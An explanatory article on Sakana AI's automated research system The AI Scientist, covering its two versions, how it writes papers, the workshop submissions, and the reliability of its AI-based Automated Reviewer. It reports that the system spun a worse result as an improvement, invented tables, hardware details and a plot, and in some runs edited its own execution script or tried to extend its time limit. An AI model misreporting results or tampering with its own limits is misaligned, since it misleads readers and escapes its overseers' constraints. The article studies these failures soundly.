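# The AI Scientist: Sakana AI's automated research system from the 2024 preprint to the 2026 Nature paper

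## What The AI Scientist is and how machine learning papers are judged

The AI Scientist is a computer program that does machine learning research and writes it up as a scientific paper. Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. A user gives The AI Scientist a research area, and the program comes up with an idea, tests it in code, writes the paper and reviews its own work. Sakana AI, a machine learning research company in Tokyo, built the program with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia (UBC) and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. The team released a first version in August 2024 and a rebuilt one in April 2025, and described both in the journal *Nature* in March 2026.

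The first version of the system, called template-based or v1, needs a code template, which is a small working experiment written by a person. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced the project, gives the example of code that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. The second version, called template-free or v2, needs only a broad theme in plain words and writes its own starting code. Both versions produce a finished PDF laid out like a conference paper, the code behind it, and a score from the Automated Reviewer, a language-model program that the team built to grade papers.

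The team chose machine learning because its experiments usually happen entirely on a computer, as Lu, Lu and colleagues explain in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), the *Nature* paper. A machine learning experiment is a program, so another program can write it, start it and read the results, whereas a chemistry experiment needs a person or a robot to handle the chemicals. In 2024 the team expected the approach to work in biology or physics too, once someone could automate the experiments. The *Nature* paper still covers only computational experiments, so the project offers no direct evidence about laboratory science.

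Earlier systems such as FunSearch and GNoME made discoveries in restricted domains without writing papers. Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that The AI Scientist should write them because people can read a paper and learn from it, a paper can describe almost any kind of study, and the existing review system of machine learning conferences offers a standard way to evaluate the output. The last reason has shaped the whole project by making review scores the main measure of success. A review score reflects how good a paper looks to a careful reader, which is related to whether its results are correct but not the same thing.

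### The people and the money

Eight people wrote the *Nature* paper. Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Tjarko Lange and Yutaro Yamada share first authorship equally. The others are Shengran Hu, Jakob Foerster, David Ha and Jeff Clune, a UBC professor and the project's principal investigator. Chris Lu led development of the template-based system, Yamada coded the core of the template-free system, and Lange coded core parts of the Automated Reviewer. Yamada and Hu joined after the 2024 preprint, which the other six wrote.

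Six of the eight team members work for Sakana AI or consult for it. Clune takes no pay from Sakana AI. He is also affiliated with Google DeepMind, which has no connection to the project. The funding came from Schmidt Futures, the Canadian research council NSERC, the Vector Institute, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme and a private donor. The people who built the system also built the program that grades its papers, and they picked which papers to send to human reviewers. This is fairly normal in machine learning, and the team discloses it, but it makes tests by outsiders more valuable.

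### One small experiment, piece by piece

A few technical terms recur in arguments about The AI Scientist. A small experiment run by the first version of the system can illustrate most of them.

The experiment uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, so 9 plus 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers train a small neural network on many sums and their answers, called the training data. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it gets those sums right. The network may have only memorised the answers, so researchers also check it on sums held back from training, called the test data. Many experiments split the held-back data into a validation set for choosing settings along the way and a test set for the final mark. The results of this experiment are from a validation set.

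Networks that learn this kind of arithmetic fit the training sums early, do badly on the held-back ones for a long time, and then improve suddenly. Researchers call this grokking and do not understand it well. In 2024 the template-based system proposed making it happen sooner by reversing the numbers in training sums, so that 3 + 5 also appears as 5 + 3, and by negating them. The natural measure of speed is the number of training steps before the network gets every held-back sum right. The system found that these changes sped up grokking significantly. Lu and colleagues called them valid and creative, but said it is unsurprising when extra variations of the training data help.

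The network's weights start at random values, so it could reach a perfect score early because of a lucky start rather than the tricks. A random seed is the number that fixes such random choices, and each new seed gives another independent attempt. The team's template trains the network with three seeds on each of its four arithmetic datasets. If the tricks help under every seed, the result is more believable, although three is still a small number.

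An ablation study tests which parts of a method improve the results by removing one part at a time. Here, that means training once with reversal alone and once with negation alone, then comparing both with the full method. If negation adds nothing, the paper should drop it. Without an ablation study, a paper can show that a combination of changes works but be wrong about why.

Reversing the training sums can also cause data leakage, in which test data appear in training and make a network look better than it is. Suppose 3 + 5 is in the training data and 5 + 3 is held back for testing. A program that reverses every training sum without checking the held-back ones will train the network on 5 + 3, including the answer. Leakage is easy to cause by accident and hard to notice from the finished paper.

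Two kinds of software run such an experiment. One is a foundation model, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* defines foundation models as models trained on large datasets to do a wide variety of tasks. The foundation model proposes the reversal trick and writes the code for it. The other is the scaffold, the surrounding program that sends the model its prompts, runs the code it returns, sends back any error message for repair, and passes the results to the step that writes the paper.

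Sakana AI and its partners wrote the scaffold, which uses foundation models trained by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This complicates comparisons between versions. A newer system may write better papers because the team improved the scaffold or because another company released a better model.

### How the field publishes

Machine learning researchers usually post a paper as a preprint, a public copy that no reviewer has checked, before submitting it to a conference. In most sciences the prestigious venues are journals, but in computer science they are the top conferences. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) names three top machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

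Volunteers from the field review the submissions. According to ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025), that year's conference had 18,325 reviewers for 11,603 submissions, and nearly every paper got at least three reviews. An area chair, a more senior volunteer, reads the reviews, leads the discussion, writes a summary called a meta-review and recommends a decision. At NeurIPS the reviewers and area chairs do not know who wrote a paper, and the authors do not know who reviewed it.

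Each reviewer gives an overall score. The Automated Reviewer follows the form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022), which runs from 1 to 10:

| Score | Label | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Award quality | Flawless, with groundbreaking impact |
| 9 | Very strong accept | Flawless, groundbreaking in at least one area of AI |
| 8 | Strong accept | Technically strong, with novel ideas and excellent impact |
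| 7 | Accept | Solid, with high impact on at least one sub-area |
| 6 | Weak accept | Solid, moderate-to-high impact, no major concerns |
| 5 | Borderline accept | Solid, and the case for acceptance is slightly stronger |
| 4 | Borderline reject | Solid, and the case for rejection is slightly stronger |
| 3 | Reject | Technical flaws or weak evaluation, for instance |
| 2 | Strong reject | Major flaws or poor evaluation |
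| 1 | Very strong reject | Trivial results, or ethical problems left unaddressed |

Lu and colleagues put the average score of an accepted NeurIPS paper at around 6, and they used 6 as the acceptance threshold when they tested their first Automated Reviewer. The guidelines define a paper with a 4 as still technically solid, while a 3 is a sign that something is wrong with the work itself. On ICLR's own form, the average 2025 submission scored 4.78 before the discussion period and 5.14 after it.

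Joanne, a user of the peer-review forum CSPaper, reports that NeurIPS switched to a 6-point scale in 2025, on which a 6 means "strong accept". The Automated Reviewer still uses the old scale.

Reviewers work mostly from the text. NeurIPS lets them decide whether to run the submitted code, and warns them to run it only in a secure environment because nobody has vetted it. Honest, competent reviewers can therefore miss a bug that isn't apparent from the paper. This also happens with papers written by people, but human authors have usually at least looked at their own code.

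### Main conferences and workshops

Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a particular theme with a lower standard for accepting papers. Workshop papers tend to present early findings, and many later become full conference papers. The team sent three AI-written papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), one of the 40 workshops at ICLR 2025, and one of the three scored above the average threshold for acceptance.

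ICBINB asked for papers about problems that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) had run into in applications. The organisers wanted negative results, in which an idea did not work. ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines* (2025) limited papers to four pages, compared with nine at NeurIPS in 2022. Reviewers were to weigh rigour, novelty, clarity and fit with the theme, and did not have to read the appendix.

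The main ICLR 2025 conference accepted 3,704 of its 11,603 submissions, or 32%. Lu and colleagues report in the *Nature* paper that the workshop accepted 70%. Sakana AI described this gap as typical, with acceptance rates of 20–30% at the top conferences and 60–70% at workshops like this one.

Acceptance rates are a rough guide to difficulty, since they also depend on who submits and what the organisers count. ICLR (2026) reports a rate of 27.4% for the following year, or 5,355 acceptances out of 19,525 valid submissions, including thousands that were withdrawn. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the rate was 39%. Still, no plausible way of counting closes the gap between 32% and 70%, and "passed peer review" is a much weaker statement about a workshop than about a main conference.

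### Two systems, three publications

The project's history is short, but the shared name makes it easy to muddle. The workshop dates below come from ICBINB (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | The team posts the preprint on the template-based system |
| 6 February 2025 | Deadline for papers at the ICBINB workshop |
| 5 March 2025 | Date for the workshop's decisions |
| 7 April 2025 | Sakana AI publishes the report and code for the template-free system |
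| 28 April 2025 | The workshop meets |
| 8 July 2025 | *Nature* receives the team's manuscript |
| 11 February 2026 | *Nature* accepts it |
| 25 March 2026 | *Nature* publishes it online |

In their April 2025 report, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) present the template-free system as a successor that no longer depends on templates written by people. The *Nature* paper gives results for both earlier systems and does not introduce a third. It calls them two modes of The AI Scientist and links to the same two public code repositories. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) likewise identifies the two configurations in the paper as v1 and v2. The *Nature* paper adds a further round of evaluation, including scores for papers that the systems wrote with a range of older and newer foundation models.

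The template-free system kept its name, but some details changed. In the *Nature* paper it writes its code with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released after the April 2025 report, so a result for "the template-free system" depends on which model it used.

*Nature* accepted an article in which the human team describes and tests its software. The computer scientist Julian Togelius was among the reviewers. The three AI-written papers went to the ICBINB reviewers instead, and the team withdrew them all after review, as it had planned.

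## The first system, August 2024: from a code template to a paper

The template-based system starts from a small experiment that already works and tries to turn it into dozens of papers, each testing a different change. Sakana AI later called this release the "Proving It's Possible" phase of the project. In the 2024 preprint, Lu and colleagues likewise said they shared the paper and code mainly to show what was possible.

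A template is a folder with a script that runs the experiment, a script that draws plots, and a blank conference paper in LaTeX, the typesetting language that most machine learning papers use. The team runs the original experiment in advance and gives the system the results as the baseline that a new idea has to beat.

### Coming up with ideas

The scaffold prompts a foundation model for a new idea, giving it the template's code and all previous ideas, starting with one or two simple ones from the team. The idea has to be feasible with the code provided, because the model gets no other datasets or resources. The model outputs a title, an outline of the experiment, and its own scores from 1 to 10 for the idea's interestingness, feasibility and novelty. After up to three rounds of revision, the scaffold adds the idea to an archive and repeats the process until it has about 50. The team borrowed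 this approach from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes new candidates by varying old ones.

The full design also adds the review scores of finished papers to the archive, so that later ideas can build on earlier results. In 2024, the team skipped this step and generated all the ideas first so that it could run the experiments in parallel. It saw no drop in average review scores. This was a reasonable way to save time, but it means the 2024 experiments didn't test whether the system can build on its own discoveries.

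The model's scores for its own ideas were nearly useless for telling them apart. The preprint includes the full archive from one run on grokking, the sudden late improvement described earlier. The team's starting idea, about changing the batch size (the number of examples used per training update), has a 6 for interestingness. Of the 50 ideas the model added, it gave 48 a 9 and the other two an 8. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the model overrated its ideas. The archive is also repetitive. For example, ideas 15 and 46 both involve tracking mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, while a network groks.

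The same model then checks whether each idea is novel by searching Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, which returns the abstracts of the top ten results for each query. The model has up to ten rounds to decide whether an existing paper overlaps significantly with the idea, and the scaffold discards ideas that fail. This check can correct the scores the model gave its own ideas. In the grokking archive, the model gave a 9 for novelty to an idea about treating grokking as a phase transition, like water freezing, but marked it as not novel after searching.

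The check is still fairly weak. The model judges its own idea from abstracts, and the idea passes if the search finds no close match. A badly chosen query can therefore make an old idea look new.

### Running the experiments

The system edits code through Aider, an open-source coding assistant that uses a foundation model to change existing programs on instruction. With the best models of the time, Aider solved 18.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from GitHub. The team considered this performance remarkable in 2024, and reliable enough to automate the whole process. The templates are also short, self-contained files, which made them easier for Aider to edit.

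Aider first plans up to five experiments. It edits the script for the first one, and the scaffold runs the script with a two-hour limit. If the script crashes or runs out of time, the scaffold returns the error to Aider to fix, with up to four attempts per experiment. After a successful run, Aider receives the results, writes notes in the style of an experimental journal, and revises the plan before starting the next experiment.

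The writing step depends on the journal, a plain text file. When the experiments are finished, Aider edits the plotting script to draw the figures, then adds a detailed description of each plot to the journal. The 2024 system could not process images, so it had to describe its plots from the code and the numbers.

### Writing the paper

Aider fills in the blank paper one section at a time, writing the introduction, background, methods, experimental setup, results and then the conclusion. It can see the sections it has already written and revises each section once as it goes. Its instructions include short tips for each section and a rule to use only real results from the notes and figures.

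The system writes the related work section later, because it needs sources. It gets 20 rounds of searching Semantic Scholar for papers to cite, and for each paper it writes a short description of where and why to cite it. The scaffold copies the bibliographic details into the file automatically, so the model can't garble them. Finally, the system goes through the whole draft to remove repetition.

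The scaffold then compiles the LaTeX file into a PDF. If compilation fails, the scaffold returns the error messages to Aider, for up to five rounds of correction. The finished PDF goes to the Automated Reviewer, which ran on GPT-4o in 2024.

### The three templates

The team wrote templates for three areas of machine learning. The templates all use very small networks and datasets to save money and computing time.

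**Diffusion models** generate data by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real examples, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate new data, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. Image generators often work this way, but the template's networks only generate points on a flat surface, which form one of four shapes: a circle, a line, a pair of crescents called moons, or a dinosaur. Lu and colleagues chose this setting partly because researchers had studied it less than image generation, which left more room for new ideas.

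**Character-level language models** predict the next character in a text. The team adapted this template from nanoGPT, a popular small program for training language models. The template uses the works of Shakespeare and two standard text datasets, enwik8 and text8. Many people have already optimised models for this task, so real improvements are hard to find.

The **grokking** template was the starting point for the modular arithmetic experiment described earlier. It suits open questions, such as what makes grokking happen earlier or later, better than the other two templates, which are mostly for improving a score.

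The language template controls less for chance than the grokking template does, since it uses three random seeds for the Shakespeare dataset but only one for each of the others.

### Results by model

The team ran each template with four foundation models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download DeepSeek Coder and Llama, but Claude and GPT-4o are available only through their developers' paid services. The table gives the preprint's results for all twelve runs, with scores from the Automated Reviewer on the 10-point NeurIPS scale.

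| Template | Model | Ideas | Judged novel | Ran successfully | Finished papers | Mean score | Best score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 | 3.82 | 6 | $250 |
| Diffusion | GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 17 | 16 | 3.70 | 5 | $300 |
| Diffusion | DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 42 | 32 | 31 | 3.32 | 5 | $10 |
| Diffusion | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 31 | 21 | 21 | 2.30 | 3 | $120 |
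| Language | Sonnet 3.5 | 52 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 4.05 | 5 | $250 |
| Language | GPT-4o | 52 | 44 | 30 | 16 | 3.25 | 5 | $300 |
| Language | DeepSeek Coder | 52 | 37 | 23 | 23 | 3.21 | 4 | $10 |
| Language | Llama 3.1 405B | 52 | 41 | 21 | 21 | 2.31 | 3 | $120 |
| Grokking | Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 47 | 25 | 25 | 3.44 | 5 | $250 |
| Grokking | GPT-4o | 51 | 51 | 22 | 13 | 2.92 | 3 | $300 |
| Grokking | DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 46 | 38 | 36 | 3.13 | 4 | $10 |
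| Grokking | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 36 | 30 | 30 | 2.00 | 3 | $120 |

Of 616 ideas, 290 became finished papers. The novelty check removed 101, and another 198 failed at the experiment stage, the largest loss at any stage. The remaining 27 got through their experiments but did not become papers. GPT-4o accounted for 24 of those because it often wrote LaTeX that would not compile.

Each model judged the novelty of its own ideas, so the novelty column is weak evidence of which model had the newest ones. GPT-4o passed all 51 of its grokking ideas, while Llama rejected 20 of its diffusion ideas, possibly because it applied a stricter standard.

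DeepSeek Coder finished the most papers, 90 to Sonnet's 83, but its papers and Llama's often lacked whole sections or results. The team read the papers and found Sonnet's consistently the best and GPT-4o's second best, which matches the order of the average scores.

Even Sonnet's average paper scored around 4, a "borderline reject". The preprint's abstract refers to papers that "exceed the acceptance threshold" of a top conference, but the highest score in any run was 6, which only meets the team's threshold. The ten papers the team chose to discuss scored between 3 and 5.

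These scores also depend on the reviewer. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues list almost the same runs with lower scores. Sonnet's diffusion papers average 2.97 there instead of 3.82, and none scores above 4. The team had switched the Automated Reviewer to a newer model by then, which probably explains the drop. The 2024 scores are more useful for comparing models within the table than for judging how good the papers were.

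### What $15 per paper pays for

The preprint's abstract gives the cost as less than $15 per paper, and Sakana AI's launch announcement gives it as approximately $15. The team divided the total cost of a run by the number of finished papers, so the figure includes money spent on ideas that failed. This round figure covers a wide range. By the numbers in the table, a paper cost roughly $7 to $13 with Sonnet, $19 to $23 with GPT-4o, and well under $1 with DeepSeek Coder.

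Most of this money went on API fees, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for each call to their models. The calls were mainly for coding and writing. An automated review cost another 25 to 50 cents. Lu and colleagues described the costs of reviewing and running the experiments as negligible.

The cost of the experiments depends on the hardware. Each run of about 50 ideas took around 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100s, which are high-end AI chips, for a total of 96 chip-hours. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $192, not far below the $250 in fees for a Sonnet run. However, the experiments left much of the chips' capacity unused, and the team expected cheaper chips to take about as long. Larger experiments would cost more.

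The figure also leaves out people's time. Somebody had to write each template, and the preprint advises users to check the code by hand before trusting a paper's results. An expert's time for this work could easily cost more than $15.

### A closer look at one paper

The preprint examines one of the diffusion papers in detail. The team calls it "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", but the system gave the finished paper a longer title beginning *DualScale Diffusion*. Sonnet proposed the idea in the sixth round of its run and rated it 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty. Its search found no close match, and as far as the team knew, the idea had not been widely studied.

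The idea starts from a plausible problem. A diffusion model has to get the overall shape of its data right, such as the outline of the dinosaur, and also the fine details. The system proposed splitting the network into two branches, a global one for the overall shape and a local one for the details. A third, smaller network would decide how much weight to give each branch at each step of removing noise. In symbols, the predicted noise is

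w₁(t) × global(x, t) + w₂(t) × local(Ux, t), with w₁(t) + w₂(t) = 1

Here x is the noisy point, t is the step, and w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. U is an "upscaling" layer that turns the point's two coordinates into four numbers, each a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The layer was meant to give the local branch a more detailed view.

The code implemented most of this. It created both branches and the weighting network, and it recorded the weights so that the system could plot how they changed over time. But the local branch used only the first two of the four upscaled numbers, so its input was a stretched and shifted copy of the original point, with no extra detail. The system's paper still described the branch as using all four numbers, so a reader without the code could not spot the mistake.

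The system measured success by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the generated points with the real ones, and lower is better. The paper covers the baseline and four versions of the new method:

| Version | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one network | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Two branches, fixed equal weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
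| Two branches, learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| Analysis of the learned weights | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Improved weighting network (final) | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

The system's headline result was a 12.8% reduction on the dinosaur dataset, from 0.989 to 0.862. Lu and colleagues checked the main numbers against the experimental logs and found that they matched and were correctly rounded. They called the results good and noted that fewer generated points landed far from the real shapes.

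The table supports a more cautious reading, because the paper's largest improvement doesn't need the learned weights, which were its main novelty. The simple version with fixed weights did better than the final model on the dinosaur, with a 17% reduction, although it did worse than the baseline on everything else.

The results may also owe a lot to chance, because each number seems to come from a single training run. The "analysis" row is apparently the learned-weights model trained again so that the system could study its weights, yet the dinosaur score went from 0.871 to 1.034, a bigger change than the headline improvement. Training each version with several random seeds would have shown whether the improvement was real.

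On the moons dataset, the final model did slightly worse than the baseline, with a divergence of 0.093 against 0.090. The system reported this as a "3.3% improvement" and wrote in its conclusion that the divergence had fallen on all the datasets. Lu and colleagues cited the moons result as an example of the system putting a positive spin on its failures.

They also found smaller faults. The system named V100 chips as its hardware when it had used H100s, and it guessed its software version. It left labels such as "Run 2" from its logs in the text, reported every intermediate experiment, and cited only nine sources. But it described the algorithm in precise notation and invented a useful plot of the weights that was not in the template. It also reported one drawback, that training took about twice as long.

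The explanation for the results is the weakest part of the paper. Because of the upscaling mistake, nothing in the design pushes one branch towards overall shape and the other towards detail. Lu and colleagues thought the network was really a "mixture of experts", a known design in which one network decides how much to rely on each of several sub-networks. The weights did change during denoising, so the branches may have specialised, but the system did not test this. It also never tried a single network as large as the two branches combined, so the extra size could explain some of the gain.

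The Automated Reviewer gave the paper a 5 and recommended rejection. Its review included sensible concerns about the simple datasets and missing theory, and a question about how the upscaling affected the local branch, but it did not identify the error. The team rated the system's work as comparable to that of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works. That seems fair for the coding but is generous for the analysis, since a beginner should notice that 0.093 is higher than 0.090.

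### The faults that the team reported

The other papers that the team discussed have similar problems. Lu and colleagues listed the main ones as general limitations of the 2024 system.

Incorrect implementations like the upscaling mistake worried the researchers because they are hard to catch. In the language template, some ideas let the network see information about later characters, which makes predicting the next one look much easier than it is. *StyleFusion*, a paper about adapting a language model to different writing styles, scored a 5 even though the system left out how it had labelled the styles and appears to have assigned the labels at random at every update.

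Unfair comparisons were also common. With at most five experiments per idea, the system rarely checked whether a new method did better only because it used a larger network or more computing time. The team suspected that *StyleFusion* worked partly because it adds parameters to the network. When the system changed the measure of success, it sometimes compared the new results with a baseline scored on the old measure.

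The system also had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger, a known weakness of language models at the time. This was a serious problem because the system had to compare results. As a partial remedy, the team saved a copy of every file the system ran so that people could reproduce and check the results.

The system could not process images, so it could not fix unreadable plots or tables that ran off the page. It also often failed to refer to its figures correctly. The team expected models with vision to solve this.

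In rare cases the system made up results. An early version of the writing prompt required an ablation study, and when the system had not run one, it sometimes invented the whole table. The team mostly fixed this by telling it to report only results it had directly observed, but it kept making up details such as the hardware used. One grokking paper contains an invented plot. The fix relied on the model following an instruction, and the team left automatic verification of results to future work.

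Finally, the ideas from different runs, and even from different models, were often too similar. For example, the team's selection of diffusion papers includes a second one about splitting the network in two, *DualDiff*. It added a term to the training objective that rewarded the two halves for behaving differently, which at least addressed the question that the dual-scale paper left open. Lu and colleagues admired it as a very different take on a similar idea.

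Some of the highlighted papers were more solid. One compared ways of setting a network's starting weights and found that Xavier and orthogonal initialisation led to grokking much sooner than the usual defaults. Another found that the network grokked faster and more consistently when its higher layers learned at a higher rate. Both results are modest but easy for others to test. The team thought a paper linking grokking to data compression had a particularly interesting idea, but the system carried it out poorly, measuring the network's complexity just by counting the weights above a certain size.

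In some runs, the system altered its own execution script or tried to extend the time limit on its experiments. Lu and colleagues recommended running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access.

They also advised against taking the papers' scientific content at face value, and suggested that researchers treat the papers as hints to follow up. That August, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the quality of the system's insights "dubious at best" in his newsletter *Import AI 383* (Clark, 2024), but found its papers eerily similar to some of the human research that the newsletter covers.

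## The Automated Reviewer and how far its scores can be trusted

The first system produced 290 papers, far more than a small team could read closely, so the project relied on the Automated Reviewer to grade them. Most of the project's numerical claims depend on the reviewer's scores, including the 2024 comparison of models and the trends the *Nature* paper reports for newer models.

### How the program reviews a paper

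The program first extracts the plain text from a paper's PDF, leaving out the figures. It then sends the text to a foundation model along with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and an instruction to act as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue. The model returns a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, and scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence rating, and a decision to accept or reject.

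The program requests five such reviews from the same model with the same prompt. They are independent in that none draws on the others, but they differ only because the model's output is partly random. The same model then acts as area chair and turns the five reviews into a final decision. It is instructed to be critical and cautious and to find consensus.

The 2024 version ran on GPT-4o, which saw one sample review beforehand and revised its own review over five rounds. GPT-4o was too harsh in its own decisions and rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Lu and colleagues therefore ignored those decisions and applied their threshold of 6 to its scores instead. The published version runs on o4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It omits the sample review and the revision rounds, and it uses the model's own decision.

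Neither version of the reviewer searches the literature, so the model can judge novelty only from what it learned in training. Lu and colleagues also chose not to give it the code or the experimental logs, because human reviewers usually judge only the finished paper. That makes the comparison with people fairer, but it means the reviewer can't catch some of the project's worst mistakes, such as the upscaling error in the dual-scale paper, which are visible only in the code.

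The team also tried a version that took the figures as input, and it did no better. An audit of AI reviewers, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), found that adding figures slightly raised the scores and made the models worse at finding errors. The models also described figures that nobody had given them.

### How to measure a reviewer

To test the program, the team ran it on papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected, and checked how often its decisions matched. It can go wrong in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the program accepts. The false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that the program rejects. Balanced accuracy averages the shares it gets right in the two groups:

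balanced accuracy = [(1 − false positive rate) + (1 − false negative rate)] / 2

In balanced accuracy, flipping a coin scores 0.5 on average, and so does rejecting everything. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match, is easier to inflate because most submissions are rejected, so a program that rejects everything is right most of the time.

The human figures come from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, in which the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling them. Lu and colleagues treated one committee's decisions as correct and scored the second committee against them. The committees agreed to accept 99 papers and reject 462. The second committee accepted 96 papers that the first rejected, and rejected 107 that the first accepted. Its false positive rate was therefore 96 out of 558, or 17%, and its false negative rate was 107 out of 206,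 or 52%. These figures give a balanced accuracy of about 0.65, although the team reports 0.66.

Human reviewing is very noisy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two committees reviewed the same papers, one rejected about half of those the other accepted, and that an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2014 gave nearly the same result. Even a program with perfect judgement would therefore often disagree with a committee, and matching human consistency is an easier standard to meet than it sounds.

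### The two validations

The 2024 test used 500 papers from ICLR 2022. For the *Nature* paper, the team used 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and a separate set of 2025 papers that could not have been in o4-mini's training data.

| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | F1 score | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 17% | 52% |
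| 2024 version (GPT-4o) | ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 31% | 39% |
| Published version (o4-mini) | ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 45% | 17% |
| Published version (o4-mini) | ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 52% | 17% |

The program and the human committee have about the same balanced accuracy. Sakana AI says the reviewer matches human performance, which is fair for this one measure. In the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues go further, writing that the program can replicate the collective judgement of human reviewers "with high fidelity". That seems too strong for a balanced accuracy of 0.66, since random guessing would score 0.5.

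Although their averages are similar, the program is lenient and the human committee was strict. On the 2025 papers, the program accepts 52% of those that people rejected and rejects 17% of those they accepted. The human committee accepted 17% of the papers that another committee rejected, and rejected 52% of those the other committee accepted.

Plain accuracy shows more clearly how this leniency hurts the program's performance. On the 2017–2024 papers, the program matched 65% of the decisions, the same share it would have matched by rejecting every paper. On the 2025 papers, it matched 63%, compared with 56% for rejecting every paper.

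### An example with 100 submissions

Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and 32 of them deserve acceptance, which is roughly the acceptance rate of the main ICLR 2025 conference. "Deserve" here just means that a human committee would accept them. Applying the error rates for 2025 papers to the program, and the NeurIPS ones to a second human committee, gives these approximate results:

| | Accepted by the program | Accepted by a human committee |
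|---|---|---|
| Of the 32 deserving papers | 27 | 15 |
| Of the 68 others | 35 | 12 |
| Total | 62 | 27 |
| Share of acceptances that are wrong | 57% | 43% |

The program accepts about 62 papers, nearly twice as many as it should, and more than half of those acceptances are wrong. Its acceptance is therefore only weak evidence that a paper is good enough. A paper picked at random has a 32% chance of deserving acceptance. That chance rises to 43% if the program accepts the paper and to 57% if a human committee does.

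A low score from the Automated Reviewer is better evidence than a high one. The reviewer rejects about 38 papers, and 33 of those rejections are correct (86%), compared with 77% of the human committee's. If it rejects a paper by The AI Scientist, the paper is probably not good enough for a main conference, but if it accepts one, a person still needs to read it.

### One added instruction changes the verdicts

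The program's leniency depends heavily on its prompt. When Lu and colleagues added an instruction to reject a paper if uncertain, the false positive rate fell from 45% to 18% and the false negative rate rose from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. Instructing the program to accept if uncertain produced a false positive rate of 88% and a false negative rate of zero.

The team concluded that neither instruction meaningfully improved the reviewer and kept the original prompt. But the stricter prompt looks better for imitating a conference. It was about as strict as the NeurIPS committee but rejected fewer good papers, and it raised plain accuracy from 0.65 to 0.74. In the example above, it would accept about 31 papers, 12 of them wrongly. This suggests that o4-mini ranks papers about as well as people do and that the published version's threshold for acceptance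 is too low.

The choice of model matters at least as much. In the same series of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while GPT-4o accepted 3%. Sonnet's scores were so high in 2024 that the team had to set the model's cutoff at 8 instead of 6. Newer models differ just as widely. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four of them review 200 articles from 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them.

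This makes it risky to treat the program's scores as absolute marks. A score of 6 means something different depending on which model gave it, and may not be equivalent to a 6 from a person.

### Do five reviews help?

The team chose to combine five reviews because this was the only technique that improved every measure, with balanced accuracy rising from 0.72 to 0.77. The evidence for this gain is thin, since combining three reviews scored 0.66, worse than a single review, and the margins of error in these tests are about ±0.1. In the main validation, the same five-review setup scored only 0.69. In 2024 the team had found that combining reviews made the results steadier but not much more accurate.

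Averaging AI reviews helps less than averaging human reviews because AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared panels of up to eight AI models with the human reviews of 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another person did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 people would, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Even together, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had raised.

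Those eight models came from different developers. The Automated Reviewer's five reviews come from one model with one prompt, so they probably share even more blind spots.

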